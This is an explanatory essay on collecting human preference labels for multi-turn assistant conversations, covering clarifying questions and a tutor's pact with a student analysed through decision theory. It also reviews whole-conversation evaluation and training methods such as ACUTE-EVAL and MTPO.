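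The tests of RePO used small Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For general instructions, they used about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs, and a language model judged the results. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, with win rates corrected for length, RePO reached 36.6% with the smaller model and 55.1% with the larger, while DPO reached 23.9% and 32.9%. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, KTO, which learns from replies marked simply good or bad, beat RePO by 63.9% to 60.1% with the larger model.

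The mathematics comparisons paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The larger model solved 90.6% of the school problems in the GSM8K benchmark after training with RePO, 87.9% with DPO and 90.8% with KTO.

Another experiment tested the idea that a method based on regret should already favor complete solutions. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens, or word pieces, from correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete version beat the truncated one. With 30,000 such pairs, the smaller model's GSM8K score rose from 72.6% to 77.7% under DPO. Under RePO it barely changed, from 80.5% to 80.3%, which suggests that the model learned nothing new from the extra pairs.

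These results support RePO as a way of training on text that other models wrote, but they are little evidence about whether raters foresee conversations. The "future" in the mathematics experiments is the rest of the model's own solution, and no user interrupts it. Kim and colleagues rely on earlier work in psychology for the claim that people judge by imagined continuations.

### Asking or answering

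Clarifying questions are a simple test of foresight because nearly all of their value comes later. If someone asks "who won the football final?", the assistant can name a team or ask which kind of football they mean. Judged only as text, the clarifying question is useless because it contains no answer.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use this case to argue against labelling single turns. A chatbot should usually answer directly, but when it lacks information, asking a question may be better. Which is better depends on how the user responds and how much the chatbot's answer then improves. They conclude that this is very hard for a rater to know without seeing the rest of the conversation, and that labels on intermediate replies could introduce destructive biases. They therefore propose an algorithm that learns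 from comparisons of whole conversations.

Judging a clarifying question may be easier than has been claimed. A rater who knows that "football" has two meanings can see that it is sensible to ask which one the user means. It is harder to judge which of several questions would help, or whether the assistant could use the user's answer.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, measured what the later turns add. They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google and that several annotators had answered. They treated each distinct answer as representing a user who meant something different by the same words.

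To label a user's question, the researchers had a model write six candidate clarifying questions. For each simulated user, a model that knew which answer that user wanted replied to each candidate, and the assistant then answered the original question using that reply. A candidate's score is the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored by the share of users it already satisfies. With three users, a direct answer that suits one of them scores a third, and a clarifying question that leads all three to the answers they wanted scores 1. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

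The candidate replies still follow the same conversation history, but the label now comes from what happened next. As a baseline, the researchers used Starling, an existing reward model trained on more than 3.8 million preferences between single replies, to rank the same six candidates. They trained three base models with DPO on each set of labels and tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers it found.

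| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, Starling's labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, labels from simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, labels from simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels from simulated outcomes beat those from Starling, a reward model trained on millions of single-reply preferences, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Starling's labels helped Llama 2, barely helped Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3. So Starling was poor at predicting which question would lead to a better outcome one exchange later.

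This does not directly test human foresight, because no human rater took part in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues speculate that human raters prefer complete but presumptuous answers to incomplete questions. Starling may have seen few clarifying questions in training, in which case its failure reflects its data more than the people who supplied it. Starling also ranked questions only against other questions, so the study did not test the choice between asking and answering that Lang and colleagues describe.

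When the system could choose whether to ask, the gains were smaller. The Llama 2 version answered directly 44% of the time and reached an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 for a system that asked equally often but at random. Its decisions to ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% for random choice. A separate model trained to predict when a clarifying question was needed agreed 59.0% of the time but got a slightly lower F1 of 23.9. Zhang and colleagues infer that their system asks when asking is useful to it, which can differ from when the user's question is ambiguous.

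The results also show that a question's value depends on the assistant that follows it up. In the main experiment, a separate model wrote the final answers. When the researchers merged it with the questioning model, F1 fell from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2 and by less for the other models. Merging may have damaged the questions as well as the answers. But a rater who predicted the user's reply perfectly could still misjudge the question if she imagined a better assistant than the one the user will get.

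Simulated outcomes also have limits. Always asking a clarifying question raised F1 even on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. The researchers take this as a sign that questions help a model recover correct answers in general. The simulated user, who knows the answer, may also be giving hints, although the researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer itself. The labels penalize an extra round of conversation only when there is a tie, but a real user might prefer a decent answer now to a slightly better one after another exchange. The study covers only conversations with one clarifying question and facts that take a few words to state, so it doesn't show how the method would do on a conversation about whether to move to another city.

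Zhang and colleagues designed the procedure so that human annotators could use it too, by answering each question and then judging the final reply. This removes the need for a forecast, at least for one exchange, but it takes more work, since six questions and four possible users make 24 short conversations for a single prompt.

### How much of the gap foresight closes

If raters perfectly predicted how the conversation would continue after each reply, and labeled every branch, their choices would supply all the missing comparisons between conversations an assistant could produce from the same opening message. Real raters probably look ahead a little, but the labels don't show how far.

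Suppose the rater finds the question one point more appealing as a message and gives the difference between the best endings a weight *w*, where 0 means no foresight and 1 means full foresight. Under the first set of values, where the table leads to an ending worth 3 more, she picks the question with probability σ(1 − 3*w*). That is 73% with no foresight, 50% with a weight of one third, and 12% with full foresight. Under the second set of values, where the question leads to the better ending, a rater who finds the two messages equally appealing and has a weight of one third also picks the question 73% of the time. A developer who sees 73% can't tell whether the raters ignored a better ending after the table or gave partial weight to a better ending after the question. To find out, the developer would have to show raters the finished conversations.

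Raters probably predict a reply's effects best when they are close and familiar, such as a rude reply annoying the user. The choice in the last round requires no forecast of later turns, but the first choice in a five-round conversation requires a forecast of four more rounds. More than half of the pairs of finished conversations diverge at that first reply, so the design relies most on foresight where raters have the least information.

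## Choosing which commitments an assistant makes

When a reply makes a promise, raters have to look far ahead, because most of the good or harm in a promise comes later, when someone wants the assistant to break it. A developer therefore has to find out separately whether people want an assistant to keep a promise it has made and whether it should have made that promise at all.

### The student's pact

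A student has a chemistry exam in three weeks. She asks her AI tutor to give her only hints, even if she begs for answers. The tutor can agree, or it can tell her that she will get an answer whenever she asks for one. Two weeks later, late at night, she begs for an answer. If the tutor agreed to her request, it can now refuse or give in.

On the day she proposes the pact, she values the possible outcomes like this.

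| Outcome | Value to her in advance |
|---|---|
| Pact, and the tutor refuses | 3 |
| No pact | 2 |
| Pact, and the tutor yields | 1 |

Without a pact, the student would have joined a study group. If she makes a pact and the tutor yields, she has neither the group nor the practice, so she ranks that outcome last. But when she begs, she prefers that the tutor yield.

If the tutor follows her preference at each moment, it agrees to the pact and later gives her the answer, so she ends up with 1, the worst outcome. A tutor that foresees that she will beg and that it will yield declines the pact, and she gets 2. A tutor that agrees to the pact and then refuses to give her the answer gets her 3. Decision theorists call these three ways of choosing myopic, sophisticated and resolute. They call the student's preferences dynamically inconsistent because she later wants to abandon the plan she liked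 best at the start, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

### Keeping a promise and making one

Once the student begs, refusing and yielding are two replies to the same prefix, so a shared-prefix comparison can show which one a rater prefers, but the result depends on when the rater is asked. If the student values yielding 2 points above refusing while she is begging, she picks it 88% of the time. On the day of the pact, she valued refusing 2 points above yielding (3 against 1), so she would have picked refusing 88% of the time given the same prefix and replies. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of label would make the replies look equally good, which is wrong for both moments. If the developer collects labels only from students who are begging, the data will show only the preference for yielding.

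A paid stranger who reads the conversation sees the pact and isn't tired, so their choice shows what outsiders think a tutor should do about such a pact. That choice probably also depends a good deal on whether the instructions ask for the more helpful reply or the one that respects the student's wishes.

None of these labels can show whether the tutor should have agreed to the pact. Suppose a second student has an exam tomorrow and needs worked answers more than practice. She values a kept pact at 1, a broken one at −1 and no pact at 2. Judged in advance, refusing is again 2 points better than yielding, so her advance comparisons after the promise look the same as the first student's, but for her the promise was a mistake. The two cases differ by a constant on everything that follows the pact, and comparisons after a shared prefix can't detect that difference. A tutor trained only on those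 comparisons would keep its promise to her, and nothing in the data would discourage it from making another like it.

If raters also compare agreeing with declining when the student first asks, the data contain evidence about making the promise. But raters choose before anyone has seen what the pact leads to, and its value depends on what the tutor will do weeks later. If the first student is sure she will beg, and puts the chance that the tutor holds out at *q*, the pact is worth 1 + 2*q* to her on average. Declining is worth 2, so the pact is better for her only if *q* is above one half. If *q* is 80%, the pact is worth 2.6, and she picks it 65% of the time. If she is certain the tutor will yield, she picks it 27% of the time. Her label combines her opinion of the pact with a guess about the tutor's reliability.

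Repeated training could make this worse, even if every rater answers honestly. Suppose a developer trains the tutor to yield, using labels from begging students. Students who have been through this learn that the pacts are worthless and start preferring a tutor that declines them, and the next round of labels teaches it to decline. Everyone now gets 2. Since new conversations no longer contain pacts, nobody can learn from them that a tutor that accepted the pact and refused to yield would have given students 3.

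### Why the student changes her mind

Economists have studied problems like the student's since Strotz (1955). In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz asked whether people stick to a plan they are free to reconsider when everything turns out as they expected. He found that they generally don't, because of how they discount (give less weight to) later benefits.

Suppose the student gets relief worth 10 if the tutor gives her the answer on the night she begs for it, and a benefit worth 16 at the exam if she works the problem out herself. She gives a weight of 1 to the present, 0.5 to anything one period away, and 0.4 to anything two periods away. On the day of the pact, the relief is one period away and the exam two, so she compares 5 with 6.4 and wants the tutor to refuse. On the night itself, the exam is one period away, so she compares 10 with 8 and wants the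 answer.

If the weights had halved with each period (1, 0.5, 0.25), she would have compared 5 with 4 in advance and 10 with 8 on the night. She would have wanted the answer both times, so she would not have proposed a pact. Strotz shows that only discounting at a constant rate like this guarantees that people will still want to follow their earlier plans, and calls it the harmony case. He thinks most people start out overvaluing whatever is close in time.

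According to Strotz, people who know this about themselves can either precommit or plan consistently. They precommit by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz did this by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier money. If they plan consistently, they choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, like the tutor that declines the pact.

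Strotz opens with a line from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tighten his bonds "if I beg you to release me". The student is asking the tutor to act like the crew and hold to the original request even if the student later tries to take it back. This is easier than relying on willpower, because the tutor doesn't feel the student's temptation.

Strotz writes that it isn't rational to keep following a plan just because it was the best one at an earlier date, but that it is rational to try today to control what one does tomorrow. In his theory, then, the pact matters on the night only if it has changed what the student can get. The choices she gave up earlier don't count, and neither does the fact that she once preferred refusal.

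He also explains that people don't precommit more often because they are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. For a tutor, this is a reason to agree to pacts with exceptions, for instance if the homework question turns out to contain a misprint.

### Whether only the future should count

*Consequentialist constructions* (McClennen, 1990) quotes the economist Peter Hammond's general principle of looking only ahead. Acts get their value from their consequences, so "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences that acceptable behaviour leads to. Suppose two students are stuck on the same problem the night before the same exam, and only one of them made a pact. By this principle, if the tutor can bring about the same results for both, it should do the same for both. The principle relies on a condition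 called separability, which means that how people rank the options still open to them doesn't depend on the parts of the tree they can no longer reach.

Hammond argues that people who reject the principle expose themselves to avoidable trouble. In a later restatement, Hammond proves that people can avoid regrettable consequences in all predictable circumstances only if their preferences form a complete and consistent ranking and satisfy the independence axiom. The axiom says that if someone likes *X* and *Y* equally, then swapping one for the other as a prize in a gamble makes no difference to how much they like the gamble. McClennen's *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990) shows that anyone who violates the axiom will abandon their own plan in some decision tree, provided that they respect separability and two further conditions linking choices in a tree to the choice of a whole plan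 at the start.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replies with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. If giving it to either child outright is worth 10 to her and a fair toss is worth 12, her preferences violate the independence axiom, which implies that a gamble between two prizes worth 10 is also worth 10.

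A mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, and her daughter wins. Her son objects that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. If only the future counts, he is right, and the loser will be right to say the same after every later toss, so nobody ever gets the treat. The mother answers that he had his chance. Machina argues that the supposed proof of her irrationality assumes separability, the condition that preferences at a branch don't depend on branches not taken. Her preferences violate that condition, but she is consistent, because she planned to toss once and abide by the result, and she still wants to. On this view, giving the treat to her daughter is fair because her son had a chance of winning it.

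The student's case is different because her preference actually changes. Machina's defence would cover a student who begs but agrees, when the tutor asks, that the pact should count, but not one who no longer cares about the pact.

Some philosophers think the mother's preferences are harder to defend. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, argues that either she lets something irrelevant to her own values decide her choice, or she isn't looking forward. One response he considers is to describe the outcomes more fully. "His sister gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "his sister gets the treat", so the mother can care only about outcomes and still refuse to toss again. But if any piece of history can be part of an outcome's description, the rule that only outcomes count no longer excludes much. *Instrumental Rationality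 Without Separability* (2018) defends her differently. If people value a fair chance for its own sake, choices that look self-defeating may serve their ends, so those choices don't show that they are irrational.

Preference data don't force a developer to choose between Hammond and Machina over a past that raters can see, because raters who see that a toss has already happened can reject a second one. But some of what people care about never appears in a conversation. Suppose many families ask an assistant which child should get a treat, and it names the older one half the time and the younger one half the time without mentioning chance. Each choice looks arbitrary. Raters would miss the fairness even if they compared two finished conversations, because it is a property of the assistant's policy.

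The same goes for what an assistant would have done. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* discusses people who care how someone else would have behaved in a situation that never arose, and suggests counting that hypothetical behaviour as part of the consequences. A student who never begs might still care whether her tutor would have held out, even though her conversation looks the same either way.

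### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, gives up separability to keep plans consistent. Resolute people pick the best plan at the start and later follow it because it is their plan, even if they would choose differently starting afresh from that point. Earlier options that are no longer available can therefore matter, because the plan was chosen from among them.

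His main argument is that sophisticated people pay for something they could have for nothing. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990) describes an entrepreneur who offers, for a modest fee, to carry out a plan on someone's behalf. Sophisticated people accept, although they would be better off carrying out the plan themselves, however things turned out. If the student could pay a friend 0.5 to lock away the answer key, a sophisticated student would pay and get 2.5, while a resolute student would leave the key in the drawer and get 3.

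McClennen himself states the most serious objection, which is that the plan worth 3 isn't available. When people reach the later choice, they will choose as they would if it were new. They can resolve to stick to the plan but can't do it, so those who try to be resolute end up as myopic choosers and get 1. Sophisticated people aren't at fault for passing up the 3, since it was never open to them.

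The objection is strongest when keeping the plan does no further good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of pain but no lasting harm. By the afternoon the money has either been paid or not, so drinking the toxin would only make the person ill. People who know they will realize this in the afternoon can hardly form the intention at midnight.

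McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier reply that drinking the toxin is rational. They judge a person's whole way of deliberating, and people who always do what is best at the moment predictably do worse in such cases than people who stick to plans they were right to adopt. Many philosophers find it absurd that anyone should drink a toxin for no further benefit. It also isn't clear that the reply meets the feasibility objection, since showing that people would be better off resolute doesn't show that they can be resolute.

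Keeping the commitment is easier to defend in the student's case than in the toxin case, because refusing her the answer on the night still brings a benefit later, at the exam. Michael Bratman, another philosopher who defends sticking to plans, gives weight to how people will see the matter when the plan is over. Once she sits the exam, the student will probably regret having got the answer, while someone who took the million and poured the toxin away has nothing to regret.

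Feasibility is also a different question for a tutor, because the student is the one who is tired. The tutor can refuse her if training has made it likely to refuse. A developer can test this by writing conversations in which a student makes a pact with the tutor and later begs it to break the pact, then counting how often the tutor yields. But if students supply the training labels while they are begging, training itself makes the resolute plan unavailable.

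### One answer at a time

The same trouble can arise without any change of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device that passes a tiny electric current through his body. Each week he can get $10,000 for turning it up one setting, an increase too small to feel, but he can never go back down for good. Every step seems worth taking, but after enough steps he is in agony and would give up the money to be back at zero.

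The same thing happens with homework. If a student has forty problems, getting the answer to any one of them hardly affects what she learns and saves her half an hour. At each request, she and a neutral rater could reasonably prefer that the tutor give the answer. But if the tutor gives all forty answers, she learns nothing. Shared-prefix comparisons at each request would favor giving the answer all forty times, and each label would be correct about that single answer.

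Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose criticism the encyclopedia also describes, doubt that people need a resolute plan to avoid this. In their view, someone with a long project only has to pass up the locally best option often enough, and it doesn't matter much on which occasions. By that standard, the tutor can give a few answers, so a pact never to give any is stricter than the student needs. But raters would have to judge a whole series of replies to tell whether the tutor had refused often enough.

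### The earlier preference or the later one

So far we have judged the tutors by the student's values on the day of the pact, which favors the resolute tutor, but the yielding tutor wins if we judge by what she wants on the night. Calling her earlier preference the real one doesn't show which measure is right, because it assumes the answer.

Strotz saw this problem and concluded that consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's own preferences should decide what they get, "has no meaning" for choices over time, because a person over time is in effect many people who disagree. He compared such a person to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the income from an estate and, each year, the eldest dies. He thought questions such as whether the eldest should be allowed to bind the next were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

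He did suggest letting people bind themselves, provided the binding starts some time ahead. He would trust people to divide resources between two future dates, since neither has the pull of the present, but would worry about decisions that bring a benefit now and a loss later. This favours the student's pact, though two weeks is much shorter than the couple of years he had in mind, and she may have made the pact in a burst of enthusiasm.

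There are also reasons to follow the later preference. On the night, the student knows how hard the problems are and how much sleep she has had, and she may have learned that the exam has moved. Strotz notes that the law typically refuses to enforce many contracts in which people sign away their future freedom. An assistant that overrides an adult's current request because of what she said two weeks ago needs to have understood her correctly then.

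Begging alone is weak evidence against the pact, because she predicted it. Strotz makes the same point about joining the army or marrying to settle down. If people never regretted such steps, even briefly, they would have had no need to bind themselves. A request that mentions something she didn't foresee is better evidence. A tutor could refuse an ordinary plea but reconsider if the exam has moved. This rule doesn't help when nothing outside her has changed and she has stopped caring about chemistry. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that values can change gradually or abruptly, because of outside forces or from within, and that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. The question is harder if the assistant helped cause the change, as it might over months of use.

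*Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* offers another approach, in which people can ask what they should do as a person who lasts through time, as well as what they should do now. The student would then look for a policy that both the planner and the tired student could accept as members of one team, perhaps hints for twenty minutes and then the answer. This works only if she is willing to see the choice that way, and she may not be at one in the morning.

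A developer who asks raters only when the student begs favours her later preference, perhaps without noticing, and one who asks only in advance favours her earlier one. Asking the student at both times, and again after the exam, would at least show how often her answers differ. Her answer after the exam doesn't necessarily settle the matter, because she may be glad of the refusal because she passed, and she might have passed anyway.

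## Comparing and training on whole conversations

To learn whether the tutor should have agreed to the chemistry student's pact, a developer could show raters two finished conversations. In one, the tutor agrees to the pact and keeps it by refusing when the student begs. In the other, the tutor declines the pact at the start. On the day of the pact, the student valued the kept pact 1 point above no pact, so raters who shared her values would pick the first conversation 73% of the time. They would see both endings and wouldn't have to predict them, but they would have to read two long conversations and weigh everything in them.

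### Choosing between two finished dialogues

For years, researchers have tested chatbots by asking people to compare finished conversations. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) proposed this method in *ACUTE-EVAL* because both of the usual tests had a flaw. People who compared single replies to a fixed conversation couldn't see that a chatbot kept repeating itself. People who chatted with a bot and then scored it on a short scale differed in how strict they were, and the first bot they tried affected how they scored the rest.

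In ACUTE-EVAL, a developer collects logs of two models chatting with people, and a rater sees one log from each model side by side. The models' messages are in colour and the people's are in grey, because the rater should judge only the models. The rater then answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and has to pick one of the two. The two chats may have been with different people, so the models may have been responding to quite different messages.

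The wording of the question affected how often raters agreed. Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings on hand-picked pairs in which a person clearly outdid a weak bot, with about 20 raters for each. On the long-conversation question, 87.5% of raters picked the same speaker, compared with 69.6% on "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" Li and colleagues also started every rater on a pair with a known right answer and threw out the choices of anyone who got it wrong.

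They then compared seven small-talk models and human speakers in all 28 pairings. The eight fell into a single order, with no case of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. So one scale seems to be enough for ranking models, at least when each result averages over many chats. Preferences between individual conversations might still form such cycles.

It is less clear whether the method separates models better than ratings do. On the question of who is more engaging, ratings had found significant differences in five of nine pairings. Comparisons of chats with people found them in three, and comparisons of self-chats, in which a model plays both speakers, found them in all nine. Self-chats are also much cheaper, but one model that did reasonably well with people soon produced nonsense when it talked to itself. On a second dataset, comparisons of chats with people did better than ratings,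 with eight significant pairings against six.

### Single replies against whole dialogues

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried five designs on the same models in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. In one, which is essentially the job-offer session, a person chats with a bot and picks between replies from two models at every turn, and the chat continues from the chosen reply. Raters were asked which response they would "prefer in a long conversation", which invited them to look ahead. The second design is ACUTE-EVAL's comparison of finished chats, and the third is a variant of it that uses self-chats. In the other two, a person talks to one model and rates either each reply or the whole chat.

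Every chat began with the person typing "Hi!" and ended once each side had spoken six times. The main model was BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. The table shows how often raters preferred it to three variants the researchers expected to be worse.

| BlenderBot against | Choosing between replies | Choosing between dialogues | Rating each reply alone | Rating each dialogue alone |
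|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |
| The same model without a minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A model one thirtieth of the size | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |

Neither kind of comparison was better in every case. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model without dialogue training often wrote things that made no sense in context, which is obvious to someone in the chat but easier to miss when reading a log of it. Comparing whole dialogues did slightly better when the models differed in reply length or in some subtler way.

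The 93% is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won more turns than its rival, excluding the first turn. If each choice of a reply counts once, the figures in the first column become 80%, 63% and 48%. The pattern is the same, but the lead of single replies in the top row drops from 23 points to 10.

Choosing between replies and choosing between dialogues took about the same labour, at 5.73 and 6.03 hours per pair of models and question. Those hours produced an average of 231 reply choices and 324 dialogue choices, so each dialogue choice took a little over a minute. That is too short to hold a chat, so the figure presumably covers only the reading. BlenderBot's messages were also short. A rater comparing two conversations with a current assistant would have many times more text to read, so the two methods probably wouldn't take similar amounts of time.

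Smith and colleagues also found a possible recency bias. When people rated every reply and then the whole chat, their ratings of later replies predicted the final rating better than their ratings of early ones. If raters of finished conversations have this bias, they will give too little weight to the opening reply, where shared-prefix comparisons need the most help. Another possible explanation is that the first turns of small talk are mostly greetings and don't matter much.

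### Readers who weren't in the conversation

People who rate finished conversations usually did not take part in them. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) asked users and outside readers the same questions. Crowd workers held 314 conversations of about 20 messages with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and rated each one on five-point scales. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders then read the log and rated it as if they had been the user.

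The outsiders hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was below 0.25 for every question. Numaya and colleagues say this is because liking a conversation is partly a matter of taste, and because different readers may focus on different messages among the 20. The outsiders could also miss what the user felt. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave the conversation 1 out of 5 for preference, while the outsiders gave it 3.67 on average. Users liked a conversation much more when they felt that the assistant spoke the way they did, but outsiders' ratings of that similarity were only weakly related to how much the user had liked the conversation.

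Those were ratings, and people may agree more when they compare conversations. The evidence from tutoring is mixed. In *PATS*, Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built a tutor that chooses its teaching strategy to suit a student's personality, such as more encouragement for an anxious child. A simulated third-grader talked about a picture or a story with this tutor and separately with a plainer one. The two dialogues share a task and a student but can differ from early on.

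Rooein and colleagues first hired educators through Prolific, an online recruitment site, to compare 200 dialogues. The educators preferred the new tutor, but they agreed little with each other (kappa below 0.2) and only 42% passed the attention checks, so the researchers doubted the result. They then recruited four expert teachers through professional channels. Three of the four judged each of 40 pairs on five questions, such as how well the tutor motivated the student, and the new tutor beat both plainer tutors on all five. Each percentage in the expert study is based on 20 pairs, so the new tutor's 75% win rate on how proactive it was means it won 15 of 20. When three language models judged the same pairs, that win rate was between 45% and 65%.

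Careful selection of raters evidently helps, but it makes whole-conversation labels expensive. Judging an entire tutoring session takes more than the factual knowledge needed to judge a single reply to a factual question. The rater also has to know how children learn and stay alert to the end.

### One user writing to two assistants

A user can compare whole conversations herself if she has two at once. On arena sites, a visitor types a message and sees replies from two unnamed models. If she continues, both models receive the same next message, each in its own conversation, and at some point she votes for one. The two conversations can differ from the first reply onward.

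But one message now has to fit two conversations. If the woman with the job offer gets a question from one model about what she would miss, and a table of pros and cons from the other, she could answer "my sister", but that would make no sense after the table. "You left out the pension" would make sense only after the table. She will probably settle on messages that fit both, such as "so what should I do?", which leave the question unanswered.

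Suppose the question leads to a conversation worth 4 if she answers it and 1 if she doesn't, while the table leads to one worth 3 either way. If each conversation had its own messages from her, she would prefer the one with the question 73% of the time. If both share a message that ignores the question, she prefers the one with the question 12% of the time, so her votes count against asking the question even though it would have helped her. A shared message can also bias the comparison if she does mention her sister, because the model that made the table can then use information the other model asked for.

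An assistant's first reply affects the rest of the conversation largely by changing what the user says next. Sending every model the same user messages removes that effect. To give each model its own messages, the woman would have to hold two separate conversations about the same job, and she would start the second knowing what she had worked out in the first. Simulated users can start afresh each time, which is one reason most of the training methods use them.

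### Side by side or one at a time

Even with perfectly fair logs, a rater compares two conversations, while a user lives through only one. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in the 1990s that this difference can reverse preferences. In one example, he used two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the bigger dictionary, but among people who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary would pay more. Without a second dictionary for comparison, it is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but easy to see that a cover is torn.

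The length of an assistant's replies is a bit like the number of entries. In Smith and colleagues' tests, raters who saw two models' replies or dialogues together preferred the BlenderBot with longer replies 74% to 77% of the time. When people rated each model alone, the win rates calculated from their ratings were only 55% to 58%. This isn't a clean test of Hsee's idea, since choices and ratings also differ in other ways. When people judged single replies, the effect of dialogue training also showed up more clearly side by side. BlenderBot beat the model without dialogue training 93% of the time in direct choices and 64% in separate ratings. When people judged whole dialogues, only the difference in length produced such a gap.

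The woman with the job offer will have one conversation, and she may never notice that it could have been a third longer. That is a reason to discount differences that only show up side by side, but some of those differences matter a great deal to her. If one assistant mentions that she could ask the employer for another week and the other doesn't, she won't know the second left it out, and only a rater who sees both conversations will notice. Separate ratings would treat the two assistants alike because both conversations felt fine.

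Shared-prefix comparisons have the same problem, since they also show two replies side by side. Asking raters for their reasons may help a developer tell useful differences from cosmetic ones. In Smith and colleagues' comparison of reply lengths, raters' reasons often included words like "information" and "detailed", but these words don't show whether the detail was useful.

### Training on one label for two conversations

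Lang and colleagues, who argued that a rater can't judge a clarifying question without seeing what follows, developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which trains on comparisons of whole conversations. MTPO first trains a preference model on existing comparisons. Given two finished conversations with the same opening, the model estimates the chance that a rater would prefer the first. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, it doesn't have to score each conversation separately.

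Training the assistant then repeats a cycle. The current assistant holds two complete conversations from one opening, with a simulated user. The preference model compares them once, at the end. Training has to turn that one number into an adjustment to every reply, and for this MTPO needs to know how good it is to send reply *y* after prefix *x*:

*Q*(*x*, *y*) is the average chance that the finished conversation beats one by a rival policy, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

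The average covers the ways the conversation could continue from *x* and *y*. The rival's conversation starts from the opening message and doesn't have to pass through *x*. Lang and colleagues admit that this "might seem peculiar at first glance", since value functions normally depend only on what comes next.

The four finished conversations from the job-offer example show why the rival starts at the beginning. With the first set of values, suppose the assistant is equally likely to open with the question or the table, and then chooses evenly among the endings. Suppose also that the rival is a copy of this assistant.

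| Finished conversation | Value | Chance of beating a rival that starts from the opening | Chance of beating a rival that starts after the same first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, ending A1 | 1 | 35% | 62% |
| Question, ending A2 | 0 | 21% | 38% |
| Table, ending B1 | 4 | 79% | 62% |
| Table, ending B2 | 3 | 65% | 38% |

Against a rival that starts from the opening, conversations that open with the question win 28% of the time on average, and those that open with the table win 72%. Under the second set of values, the two figures swap. Against a rival that starts after the same first reply, both openings win 50% of the time under either set, so training can't learn which to choose. The missing information is again the prefix constant, which the comparison includes when the rival starts from the opening.

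MTPO then updates the assistant so that the new probability of each reply is proportional to

*p*₀(*y* | *x*)^(αη) × *π*(*y* | *x*)^(1 − αη) × exp(η *Q*(*x*, *y*)),

where *p*₀ is the starting model, *π* is the current assistant, α is the strength of the penalty and η sets the size of the step. The part with *p*₀ pulls the assistant back towards its starting point, the part with *π* stops it from changing too fast, and the exponential favours replies that tend to win. If the evenly choosing assistant is also the starting model and η is 1, one update raises the chance of opening with the table from 50% to 61%. It also raises the chance of the better ending after either opening from 50% to 54%.

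Because the rival is a copy of the assistant, it improves too, and a conversation that used to win easily may soon lose. Lang and colleagues prove that the cycle converges to a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, with the penalty included. This holds even if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The proof assumes a setting small enough to store a separate entry for every situation, and the version for language models takes several shortcuts, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the experiments.

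### Teaching a simulated student

Lang and colleagues tested MTPO in an environment called Education Dialogue. They had Gemini Ultra, a Google model, write conversations between a teacher and a student about school topics. Each student had a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work, which the teacher did not know in advance. They trained two small T5 models on these conversations, one to play the teacher and one to play the student. Gemini then compared pairs of whole conversations on criteria such as whether the teacher explained things clearly and left room for the student's questions.

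For comparison, they trained other teachers by standard RLHF. One learned from labels on single replies, made by a judge instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole conversation. Another learned from a Bradley–Terry reward model that scored whole conversations. The table shows how often Gemini preferred the better version of MTPO across 1,000 conversations.

| Comparison | Smaller model (770 million parameters) | Larger model (3 billion) |
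|---|---|---|
| MTPO against the starting model | 91% | 96% |
| MTPO against RLHF on single replies | 72% | 95% |
| MTPO against RLHF on whole conversations | 71% | 86% |
| RLHF on whole conversations against RLHF on single replies | 55% | 82% |

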